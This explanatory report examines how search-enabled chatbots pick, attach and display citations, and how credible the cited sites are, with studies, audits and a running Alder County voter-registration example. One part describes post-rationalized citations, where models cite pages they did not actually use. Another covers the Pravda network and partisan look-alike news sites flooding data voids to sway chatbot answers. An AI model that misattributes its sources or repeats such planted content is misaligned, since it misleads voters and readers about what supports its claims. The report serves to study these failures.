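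Even a chatbot that follows the evidence depends on which sources it treats as authoritative. The chatbot that Linegar and colleagues built in 2024 took most of its basic facts about election security from CISA, the federal agency. Some of CISA's pages have since disappeared. Norden told Hendrix that AI companies should prepare in case formerly trusted agencies publish false information about elections. He did not know whether chatbots would keep citing those agencies.

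## How a citation gets attached to an answer

A chatbot with web search goes through about six steps to show a link: it decides whether to search, writes search queries, retrieves pages, selects passages from them, drafts the answer and attaches the links. Suppose that in mid-October 2026 a user asks, "Can I still register to vote in Alder County?", the invented county from the ballot rumour. An error at any step can leave her with a wrong date or a misleading link, and she sees little besides the finished answer.

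### Deciding whether to search

The model usually decides whether to search, guided by instructions in the system prompt. In Anthropic's midterm test, Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of the prompts and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. However, all three example prompts Anthropic published mention 2026, a strong hint that the answer requires recent information, while the question about Alder County contains no date.

Time cues in a question, such as a year or the word "recent", seem to affect how well a chatbot handles it. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave commercial models 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 about news that broke after the models' training had probably ended. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well they handled the news questions, both models scored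 about 0.84 when the question contained such a cue and less than 0.6 when it didn't. The score also depends on answering correctly, so part of the drop could be because the questions without cues were harder. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it answered correctly 38 of the 39 times it searched.

Models also differ in how often they search across topics. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real conversations to four models through programming interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them, DeepSeek on 58%, Grok on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. Sonnet's 95% search rate on election questions may therefore be due more to a general tendency to search than to special treatment of elections. In everyday ChatGPT conversations, travel questions led to searches more often than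 health questions did.

The company can only partly change how often a model searches by changing its instructions. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478 per 1,000 prompts, still far more than GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

Search does not always improve a chatbot's answers. An AI judge rated GPT-5.3-chat's answers as more factual with search than without it, but Claude's as slightly less factual with search. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search improves accuracy on questions that have an answer but makes models less likely to abstain when a question has none.

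When the model doesn't search, its answer is just as fluent but normally has no links. In Gemini, a missing Sources button means that the app supplied no links for that reply, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. Gemini may still have searched. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from search-enabled models in March and April 2025. No search was logged for 15.6% of the answers, while 30% had no citations, so about 14% followed a search but cited nothing.

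Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers in that study. This may be partly because the answers came through programming interfaces. Google documents one that returns source links separately from the text, so the developer has to display them.

### From the question to a handful of passages

For the Alder County question, the model might write the query "Alder County voter registration deadline 2026". In the conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 words, but almost all queries had fewer than 15. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, a method known as fan-out. Claude sent one, read the results and then wrote the next. Later queries tended to add dates, places and names.

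The model also draws on earlier messages when it writes a query. This helps if the user has already mentioned her state, but if she has been discussing her sister's move to another state, the model may search for the wrong Alder County. The answer can then be useless even if every later step works correctly. A query can also carry over a false premise. For example, a search for the county's "4,000 extra ballots" mostly finds pages repeating the rumour.

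A search engine then returns a list of pages. Amani and colleagues found that DeepSeek's search engine returned about five pages per query, while ChatGPT's returned about 14 per query, or 43 per prompt across all queries. The engines tend to return different websites, so two chatbots may start from different evidence. If the election office's page is not on the list, the chatbot is unlikely to cite it.

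The system may divide the pages into passages and give the model only those that seem most relevant. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, did this for ALCE, their benchmark of how well models cite sources. They used 100-word passages and usually gave the model five. On one set of questions, the top five passages contained only 57% of the answers the researchers were looking for.

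Current models can read much more text at once, but they can still receive a passage without its context. The county's page might say that online registration closes on October 6 and, two paragraphs later, that residents can register in person until Election Day. If the system selects only the paragraph about online registration, the model may tell the user that she is too late to register. The link would lead to the right page, and the October 6 deadline would be there, but she could miss her chance to vote if she relied on the answer.

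To draft the answer, the model combines the passages with the conversation and what it learned in training. Popular Science points out that an ordinary search makes it obvious when there is little information on a subject, whereas a chatbot is more likely to put together some kind of answer. Amani and colleagues found that at least 15% to 20% of the claims in chatbots' answers had no support in any page the search returned. These claims probably came from training and received the lowest ratings for factual accuracy.

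### Two ways to attach the links

In one method, the model cites sources as it writes. The system numbers the passages and instructs the model to put the right number after each statement, and program code turns the numbers into links. The model predicts these numbers the same way it predicts words, so it may choose the wrong number, leave one out, or put a single number after a sentence that makes two claims. The numbered list limits invented addresses, because a valid number always leads to a page that the search found. Amani and colleagues classed only 1% to 2% of cited addresses as invented.

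The other method is to attach citations afterwards. The model first writes an answer without links, then a separate step compares each sentence with the available passages and links it to the best match. This requires extra computation but works even with a model that is poor at following a citation format. However, the best match may resemble the sentence without supporting it. For example, the matching step may link a statement about the 2026 registration deadline to a page about the 2024 deadline because the wording is almost the same.

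Outsiders often can't tell which method a product uses. Google's programming interface, for example, can return a list that either method could produce. The list shows where each passage of an answer starts and ends and identifies by number the pages cited for it. In Google's example, one page is cited for the statement that Spain won Euro 2024, and two are cited for the next statement.

Gemini's Double-check feature looked for sources after the answer was finished. When the user pressed a button, Google searched for content related to the answer's statements. It highlighted a statement in green if it found something similar, and in orange if it found something different or nothing relevant. Google warned on its 2024 help page that a green statement's link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response".

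### Citation recall and precision

Researchers need a way to score the links that either method produces. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, introduced two measures that later studies have adopted:

- **Citation recall** is the share of statements needing evidence that their citations fully support.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

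Under this definition, almost every statement about the world needs evidence, even an obvious one. Liu and colleagues exclude only things like a chatbot's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. A citation supports a statement if a reader could correctly say "According to this page," followed by the statement.

The reply about Alder County might contain five statements and six links:

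| Statement | Links | What the pages contain | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online registration closed on October 6. | A | A gives the date. | Yes |
| You can still register in person. | B, C | B confirms it. C is about road repairs. | Yes |
| You need proof of address. | D | D lists the required documents. | Yes |
| The election office closes at 5 p.m. | E | E gives the opening hours. | Yes |
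| You can bring a friend to translate. | F | F gives only the office's address. | No |

The links fully support four of the five statements, so recall is 4/5, or 80%. Four of the six links (A, B, D and E) support their statements, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Removing link F would raise precision to 80% without changing recall. Removing the unsupported statement along with its link would also raise recall, to 100%.

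Recall and precision are most useful together, because a chatbot could achieve high recall with poor precision by attaching every page it found to every sentence. A single good link in a long answer would give it perfect precision but leave most of its statements without support.

Counting is harder when a page supports only part of a statement. If the third statement said that the user needs proof of address and photo identification, one linked page might cover only the proof of address and another only the identification. Liu and colleagues would count both links as supporting, because the pages cover the whole statement only when combined. If one page covered the whole statement, a link to a second page that covered only half would not count as supporting.

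A high score on either measure means that the answer matches its sources, which may themselves be wrong. For example, if page A gives the deadline for an earlier election, the first statement is false but still has full support.

Liu and colleagues relied on human judges, which is slow and expensive. ALCE instead uses a language model to check whether one text implies another, so researchers can score thousands of answers automatically. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counted nine studies that reused ALCE, the most for any benchmark.

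Gao and colleagues used ALCE to compare the two ways of attaching links. When a 2023 version of ChatGPT received five passages and cited them as it wrote, recall was 74% and precision 73%. When it answered from memory and a separate program then matched each sentence to a passage, both fell to 27%. The answers were nearly as accurate, so the program had often failed to find a supporting passage for a correct statement.

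Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, were more favourable to adding citations after writing the answer. On ALCE's questions, their most advanced version of that method included 75% of the citations on a reference list, compared with 37% for the most advanced version of citing while writing. Citing afterwards also scored twice as high on a measure combining precision and recall. On FEVER, a set of short factual claims, citing while writing was more precise but found far fewer of the relevant sources.

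These results are less contradictory than they look because the model in Gao and colleagues' test wrote without seeing any pages, whereas the advanced version in the later test retrieved evidence and checked the draft against it. Saxena and colleagues found that adding retrieval made the largest difference under both methods. A company that wants better citations should therefore probably improve its search before worrying about when to attach the links.

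### When the cited page is not the source of the answer

A chatbot asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" and link to a page that confirms it. The link is correct, but the model could almost certainly have answered from its training alone. It may have written "Berlin" first and then cited a page that matched.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also influenced what the model wrote. It uses the term "post-rationalization" for citing a page to fit an answer the model already had. Citations that a separate step adds after the answer is written are unfaithful by design, since that step plays no part in writing the answer. Citations that the model writes itself may or may not be faithful.

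To test this, Wallat and colleagues took a short phrase from a cited answer by Command R+, a model built to answer from documents and cite them. They added the phrase to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The added words gave the model no good reason to cite that passage, but it sometimes did. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but not cited in the first answer, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

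In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead.

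Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control without the extra words. In it, the model always cited a passage again if the first answer had cited it for something else. With the extra words, it did so only 79% to 90% of the time. A repeat citation of such a passage is therefore weak evidence that the words attracted it, which makes Wallat and colleagues' 55% hard to interpret. When the altered passage was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, Khan and Bhuyan's model switched its citation to that passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. These rates are well below 57%, but the models and scoring rules also differed. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to search and give correct answers did no better, so rewarding correct answers does not seem to teach a model to cite faithfully.

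These experiments show that a few matching words can attract a citation, but they don't directly measure how often a model answers from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured this in *Cited but Unused* by replacing a fact, typically a date, with a false one in all the passages. A model that gave the replacement had used the passages, while one that gave the original fact had relied on memory. Memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify, depending on the model. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89% of the remembered claims, about as often as they did to the others.

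The rate depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For one model, it was 4.6% when they moved it by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. Some models may therefore have read the passage and rejected an absurd date rather than ignored the page. All the models were small by current standards, so the rates may not hold for ChatGPT or Gemini.

A chatbot may cite a page that it didn't use to produce its answer. This often doesn't matter to a user who opens the link. If she asks for a voter registration deadline and the county's current page confirms the chatbot's answer, she can rely on the page. It matters more if she doesn't open the link, because she may assume the deadline came from that page when it actually came from the model's training data about an earlier election.

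The difference also matters when the evidence is mixed. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement improves sleep, and the model has learned in training that it does. The search finds two pages that agree and one that reports a trial with no effect. If the model cites only the pages that match its answer, the user can open both links, find support for the answer and never learn about the trial. Recall and precision would both be 100%. Wallat and colleagues are especially concerned about medicine and law, where documents are complex and a reader may struggle to judge whether a page supports the answer.

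A chatbot can also fail to cite a page that supports its answer. Amani and colleagues report that between 14% and 53% of claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the chatbot had not cited. Users lose a chance to check those claims, and publishers may lose credit for their work. But many pages repeat the same facts, so finding a claim on an uncited page doesn't prove that the model took it from there.

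A long list of links does not show that the model used many sources. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, found that Perplexity cited about 16 sources per prompt and ChatGPT about seven, but ChatGPT's cited pages scored roughly four times as high on a measure of how much each page seemed to shape the answer. The measure relies on signs of resemblance, such as shared wording, so it cannot show that the page caused the resemblance.

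### How the links appear on screen

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked nine chatbots 30 questions in July 2025 and studied how each displayed its sources. They describe the designs along five dimensions. A chatbot can use several options, so the numbers in a row can add up to more than nine.

| Dimension | Options and number of chatbots using them |
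|---|---|
| Place on the screen | In the text (9), sidebar (6), footer (5), header (2) |
| Position relative to the answer | Within it (7), before it (2), after it (2) |
| Screen element | Button (6), drop-down list (5), tooltip (5), larger pop-up preview (4), card (3) |
| What the link shows | Web address (8), icon (7), text (7), number (5) |
| What the user can do | Click (9), hover to see a preview (7), highlight text to quote or cite it (3) |

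The placement of a link affects whether a user can tell which statement it belongs to. A link within the text points to a particular sentence, although one at the end of a paragraph may cover the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. If the links are listed in a sidebar, the user has to match them to statements herself. But many links within the text can make an answer harder to read, which is a reason to put some of the details elsewhere.

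The link's label also matters, because few people in the researchers' small user study opened the sources. Users can at least see whether a page belongs to an election office or a blog when the link shows the site's name or icon. With only a number, they have to click or hover over it to find out, and most phones don't support hovering.

The number of references also varied widely. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 per answer and DeepSeek 2.1, while Claude gave exactly ten every time. Ouyang and Narechania suspect that a setting fixed Claude's number at ten. If so, Claude's list may have shown the top search results rather than the pages that supported the answer.

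Gemini's Sources button now opens a side panel that can mix citations supporting the answer with further reading. According to Google, the links may include "related content" for users who want to "dig deeper". A user who opens a link and doesn't find the answer's claim there can't be sure whether the citation is wrong or Google only meant the page as further reading.

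## Which pages chatbots cite

A chatbot can cite a page accurately and still mislead if the page is unreliable. Shortly before the midterms, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon looks like a local newspaper, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that NPR could not find out who runs the site. If the page did describe the plan, a voter who opened the link would think she had checked the answer.

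### How researchers rate a source

Most large studies rate the website rather than the page because reading tens of thousands of cited articles is impractical. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), an American rating site, sorts outlets into levels of factual reliability from very high to very low. Researchers look up each cited site and count how many links fall into each level. Xu and colleagues used a finer scale called PC1, which combines several sets of expert and public ratings into a score from 0 to 1 for 11,520 sites. Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86 and Facebook 0.41.

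A site's rating is a weak guide to the quality of any single page on it. On YouTube, for example, a hospital's videos and those of a seller of miracle cures get the same score. Many sites have no score. Xu and colleagues could score 60% of the links in AI Overviews and 49% of those in ordinary results, and a site as new as the Beacon probably has no score. The ratings also depend on the raters' judgments about politics and the press, which may suit American outlets better than Kenyan or Polish ones.

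Fact-checking databases list false claims rather than untrustworthy sites, so a researcher can use them to see whether a cited page repeats a debunked claim. This is more precise than judging a page by its site, but it works only for claims that fact-checkers have checked.

Researchers often use checklists to assess health pages. Under the JAMA benchmarks of 1997, a page should name its authors, list its references, give its dates and disclose who owns or sponsors it. DISCERN, a 16-item British questionnaire, covers information about treatments, including whether the page describes their risks. Someone has to read every page to apply the checklists, and a well-referenced page can still recommend a treatment that doesn't work.

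### The same claims from a fact-checker and a believer

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots cite less credible pages to users who already believe a false claim. Their study, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, was presented at EACL 2026, a language technology conference. They took 100 claims from fact-checking articles, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues in various countries. They put every claim to each assistant in six wordings, three from a user who wanted to check the claim ("Is it true that...?") and three from a user who believed it and wanted to know more. They kept web search on throughout and rated the cited sites mainly with MBFC's data on about 8,000 domains.

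| Assistant | Links per conversation | Non-credible links, fact-checker | Non-credible links, believer | Conversations citing disinformation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14 | 1.8% | 2.7% | 14% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 20 | 1.9% | 2.2% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4% |

The believer's wording made little difference to the credibility of the links. GPT-4o's share of non-credible links rose by about one percentage point, too little to rule out chance, and the other three assistants' shares barely changed. No assistant's share of credible links fell by as much as three points. Vykopal and colleagues call the overall effect small but significant. Their believer sent only one message, so the test doesn't show what happens when a user keeps pressing the claim.

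The subject mattered more. For GPT-4o, 4.6% of rated links on the war in Ukraine were non-credible, compared with 1.3% on health.

When a chatbot gives many links, even a small share of bad ones can affect a lot of conversations. About 2% of GPT-5's rated links were non-credible, but it averaged 20 links per conversation and cited a disinformation site in 15% of conversations. Perplexity gave far fewer links and cited such sites in 3.5% of conversations.

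A chatbot may cite a propaganda site as the origin of a claim that it then rejects, so the researchers also counted how many factual statements relied on non-credible pages. The share was 1.4% for GPT-5 and 0.1% for Perplexity. Qwen Chat averaged 1%, but its failures were more serious because, in answers that cited non-credible pages, those pages supported about 60% of the factual statements.

GPT-5 sometimes switched automatically to a longer reasoning mode. Its non-credible share was 0.4% in those conversations and 2.2% in the rest. Longer reasoning may help a model reject poor pages, but because the switching was automatic, the two sets of conversations may also have involved different questions.

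These results probably overstate how well the assistants perform, because the claims came from published fact checks and a reliable page existed for nearly all of them. Between 16% and 35% of the links, depending on the assistant, went to fact-checking sites.

### Data voids and the Pravda network

A data void is a subject with few reliable pages, so a search returns mostly poor ones. Late on election night in Alder County, the invented county with the rumour about 4,000 extra ballots, the election office may not have published its ballot log yet. Every page that mentions the ballots would then repeat the rumour. A better search engine would not help, because no reliable page about the ballots would exist yet.

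In some countries, chatbots have fewer good pages to cite, or make less use of those that exist. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) reports that language models there use less local and less diverse news than search engines do. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined seven AI systems across 77 countries and found that they amplified the dominance of a few media owners more where people trust the news less. The correlation was moderate (−0.47 across the 40 countries with trust data) and does not show that distrust is the cause.

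Anyone can deliberately fill a data void by publishing enough pages. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. Because few people read these sites, researchers suspect that the network is aimed at search engines and AI systems. Its pages could reach a chatbot's answers through training data or a web search. If a chatbot links to five of these sites, it appears to have five sources, even though all five copied the same one.

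Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the HKS Misinformation Review that four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. They thought a lack of reliable coverage explained these cases better than successful manipulation of the models. The two results may differ largely because NewsGuard asked only about false claims that the network had spread.

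The evidence from Vykopal and colleagues fits the more cautious view. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of which had links to Russian propaganda outlets. But established Russian outlets were at least as much of a problem as the new network. GPT-4o cited the network's News Pravda site only eight times in 8,416 links, compared with 12 times for the English edition of the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

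When reputable publishers block web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, chatbots can be left with fewer reliable sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) tracked state-funded media in the kind of web data that developers use to train models. In 2024, as publishers opted out of crawling, the number of pages from editorially independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from government-controlled outlets changed far less. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, cite similar research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Newspapers have good reason to stop companies from taking their work for free, but propagandists want their pages collected.

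### Partisan sites that look like local news

According to Huo, the Kalamazoo Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive House race, and ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. Google's products did not promote them, so a company can apparently keep such sites out of its answers, either by deliberately screening them or by ranking search results better.

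Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a similar problem, which NewsGuard's analysts had found a month earlier in an audit for Politico. The analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer told the user that the site was partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

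The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24 answers) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24). With so few answers per chatbot, the data can distinguish those two but not most of the chatbots in between. NewsGuard designed the prompts with these sites in mind, so the 48.2% isn't an estimate for election questions in general. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This need not reflect a political preference in the chatbots, because NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period.

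The failure to disclose is the more important result, since readers often can't judge a site by its name. Two of the sites, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator, covered Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media is behind the first, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind the second. The Juneau Independent, a genuine local outlet, had to explain that it had no connection to The Alaska Independent. A voter who sees "The Alaska Independent" on a link would have to look up its owner to learn what she is reading.

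Openly partisan pages are less of a problem. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models about each of the 35 Senate races daily for the last 18 days before the midterms. Almost a fifth of GPT's citations were to the candidates' own campaign sites. These sites are as one-sided as the Beacon, but voters can see whose they are, and they may be the best source on what the candidates promise.

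### Pages written by AI

Chatbots sometimes cite pages written by a language model. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, which classed about 16% as probably AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

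The true figure may be higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated news. If it missed the same share of the AI-generated pages that chatbots cited, about 23% of all cited pages would be AI-generated. This estimate is rough because people may have written some of the 105 articles.

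AI-generated text is not necessarily false. Pangram flagged some papers in PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical research, whose authors may have used AI only to improve their English. The greater danger is circular evidence, in which one model makes up a claim, a website publishes it, and a second model cites that page. The claim then appears to have an independent source. Factually, one of the sites with the most AI-generated pages in the study, calls itself an AI-powered research tool and acknowledges on its home page that accuracy is hard.

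Health had the largest share of all cited sources in Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, at 16.3%, compared with 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics, although they name the environment as the worst topic. About 12% of health answers had no citations, the highest share of any topic and twice that of politics.

### Official pages that change

Government sites are usually the safest sources for a chatbot to cite, but only while the government keeps them accurate. Many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's August test led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. A user who finds a dead link at least knows she can't check the claim.

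Users get no warning when an agency rewrites a page that a chatbot cites. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its page on autism and vaccines to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, although large studies in several countries had found no link. A chatbot that repeated the new wording would have cited the page correctly, and most rating systems would have treated the site as highly credible until somebody revised its rating.

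Rules based on the type of site have the same weakness. Vykopal and colleagues counted government websites as credible in general, yet the Russian foreign ministry's site was among the non-credible sites that the assistants cited most often, so the researchers must have made exceptions. A chatbot could depend less on any one agency by comparing its guidance with that of medical societies or foreign health authorities, but it would need a way to decide between them when they disagree.

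### Different sources each time

The sites a chatbot cites can also vary from run to run even when the content of the cited pages stays largely the same. Sielinski (2026) found this in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* by sending sets of 200 shopping questions to Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI's SearchGPT, once a day for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. In one sample on running gear, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations and Runner's World about 6%. But the plausible ranges, 5.5% to 12.5% and 4% to 8%, overlapped, so Sielinski could not say which site was really cited more often.

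Sielinski works for a company that measures how often AI systems cite its clients' sites. The sources cited may vary less for questions about elections than for questions about shoes, but two voters who ask the same chatbot the same question may still get different sources.

The choice of model makes a much larger difference. Miyazaki and Thompson collected more than 15,750 answers and found that most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government sites, which Claude almost never cited. More than half of Claude's citations went to news sources. The type of question matters too. When ISD asked how to vote rather than about the Senate races, GPT-5.5 cited almost only government pages.

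### Whether AI Overviews cite better pages than ordinary search

Two large studies reached opposite conclusions about whether Google's AI summaries cite more credible sites than its ordinary results. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) compared the two worldwide in 2024 and 2025 and found that the summaries cited more low-credibility sites and fewer high-credibility ones. Xu and colleagues studied American searches in spring 2026 and found that the sites cited in AI Overviews had an average PC1 credibility score of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page.

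Xu and colleagues suggest that the rating scale explains the discrepancy. Aral and colleagues used MBFC's categories, which can't distinguish between two outlets in the same category, while PC1 can. But AI Overviews still scored higher when Xu and colleagues repeated their own comparison with MBFC's ratings, which weakens this explanation. They found no clear difference with a third measure, based on which news sites link to each other.

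The result depends much more on which of the ordinary links one counts:

| Ordinary results counted | Average score, AI Overview | Average score, ordinary results |
|---|---:|---:|
| First link | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| First three links | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| First five links | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| First ten links | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Whole first page | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Half of the links on the first page of search results led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% in AI Overviews. Those platforms score badly and mostly appear lower on the page. People who used to open the top result were therefore reading a slightly better site than the average source in an AI Overview, although the first page as a whole was worse.

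This doesn't fully reconcile the two studies. Aral and colleagues drew mainly on older collections of questions, and Xu and colleagues on trending searches. Google may also have improved its selection of pages between the studies. Applying both ratings to the same searches, with the same rule for counting links, would show how much the findings actually conflict.

The studies also seem to disagree about small websites. Aral and colleagues found that AI summaries link to little-visited sites less often than ordinary search does. Xu and colleagues found that the five most common sites received 47% of the ordinary links but only 20% of the links in AI Overviews, which looks like greater variety. Both findings can be true if AI Overviews spread their citations over many sites that are all fairly popular.

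### Labels, licences and approved lists

One remedy is to tell readers how reliable a source is. Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension has shown its ratings beside the sources in ChatGPT and Gemini. The extension costs $4.95 a month, so it mostly reaches people who already worry about their sources. Nobody has published a test of whether it helps them judge a chatbot's answers.

The best evidence comes from ordinary browsing. In a 2022 study in Science Advances, Aslett and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to install an earlier version of the extension. On average, the labels did not measurably improve the news people read or reduce their false beliefs, though the heaviest readers of unreliable sites did seem to move to somewhat better ones. Chatbot users might pay more attention to a label inside the answer, or less if they rarely look at the sources.

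A chatbot company could instead name a site's owner in the answer, for example by adding that One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. Anyone can check that fact, so it is less open to charges of bias than a reliability score. For a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose owner NPR could not identify, the chatbot could say that the owner is unknown.

Licensing is meant to increase the supply of good pages that chatbots can cite. AI companies pay publishers for access, which gives newspapers a reason to let the crawlers back in and money to keep reporting. Aral and colleagues recommend licensing but did not test whether it leads to better citations. Miyazaki and Thompson offer weak evidence that it might. GPT cited the Associated Press, which has had a licensing agreement with OpenAI since 2023, more than any other news outlet. But the AP is also the standard source for American election results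 and might have come first without a deal. Licences may also favour large publishers over a small local paper that has the only reporter at the county election board.

The strictest remedy is a list of approved or preferred sites. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the 25 most-cited sites received 24% of all citations but accounted for 3% of the AI-generated pages. A chatbot that cited only those sites would avoid nearly all of those pages but would lose about three-quarters of its citations, many of them presumably good. Perplexity's results in the EACL study suggest that a chatbot can be selective without limiting itself so severely, but outsiders don't know whether Perplexity uses such a list.

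A list of approved sources would have excluded the Kalamazoo Beacon, and also the Juneau Independent unless someone had added it. In a data void, the list might leave the chatbot with nothing to cite. The chatbot would then have to say that it had found no reliable page, and participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment liked that kind of reply less than a false answer.

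## How often the cited page supports the answer

A reliable page is useful as a citation only if it contains what the chatbot attributes to it. Two large audits checked this for Google's AI Overviews in 2026. The cited pages failed to support 11% of the claims in one audit and about 43% of the statements that had a link in the other, which covered health questions.

### How to audit an answer

Auditors first split the answer into single claims, because one sentence can be partly right. For example, a sentence in an AI Overview listed the 2026 NFL Draft's dates (April 23 to 25), city (Pittsburgh) and main venues (Point State Park and Acrisure Stadium). Xu and colleagues used a language model to split this sentence into two claims, one about the dates and city and one about the venues. The model also replaced pronouns with names so that each claim would make sense by itself.

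The auditors then download the cited pages. Some sites block automated downloads, and some pages change between the answer and the download, so a claim may look unsupported even though the cited page supported it when the chatbot answered.

Next, a judge, usually another language model, checks whether the cited pages support each claim. Because the model can be wrong too, people judge a sample of the same claims, and the auditors compare the two sets of judgments.

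### AI Overviews on trending searches

Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending searches to Google, and 7,583 of them (13.7%) produced an AI Overview. Searches phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches.

Google showed an overview for 7.5% of political searches. This is consistent with its statement that it holds overviews back on sensitive topics, but the form of the searches may also have mattered. Across all topics, 3.4% of two-word searches, such as a candidate's name, produced an overview. The rate for beauty and fashion, which is not a sensitive topic, was lower than for politics, while the rate for health was 26.6%.

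The overviews contained 98,020 claims that the researchers could check. They used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to compare each claim with all the pages that its overview cited and to assign one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Example of a claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|---:|
| Clear: a page states the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners*. | 84.6% |
| Vague: a page supports it in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
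| Ambiguous: the pages disagree | The film *Good Grief* dates from 2024. | 1.4% |
| Incorrect: a page contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. | 2.7% |
| Omitted: no page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS. | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count 11.0% of claims as unsupported. For 4.1% of claims, a cited page contradicted the claim or the pages conflicted with one another. The other 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers had retrieved.

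Some of those missing claims may have had support. The researchers did not download pages from social media or video sites, so a claim taken from a YouTube video could count as omitted. If the unread pages supported every claim they could have, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also distorted the results, because Google takes them from a live feed and the figures on the weather pages had often changed by the time the researchers downloaded them. In the climate category, which consisted mostly of weather searches, only 48% of claims counted as supported.

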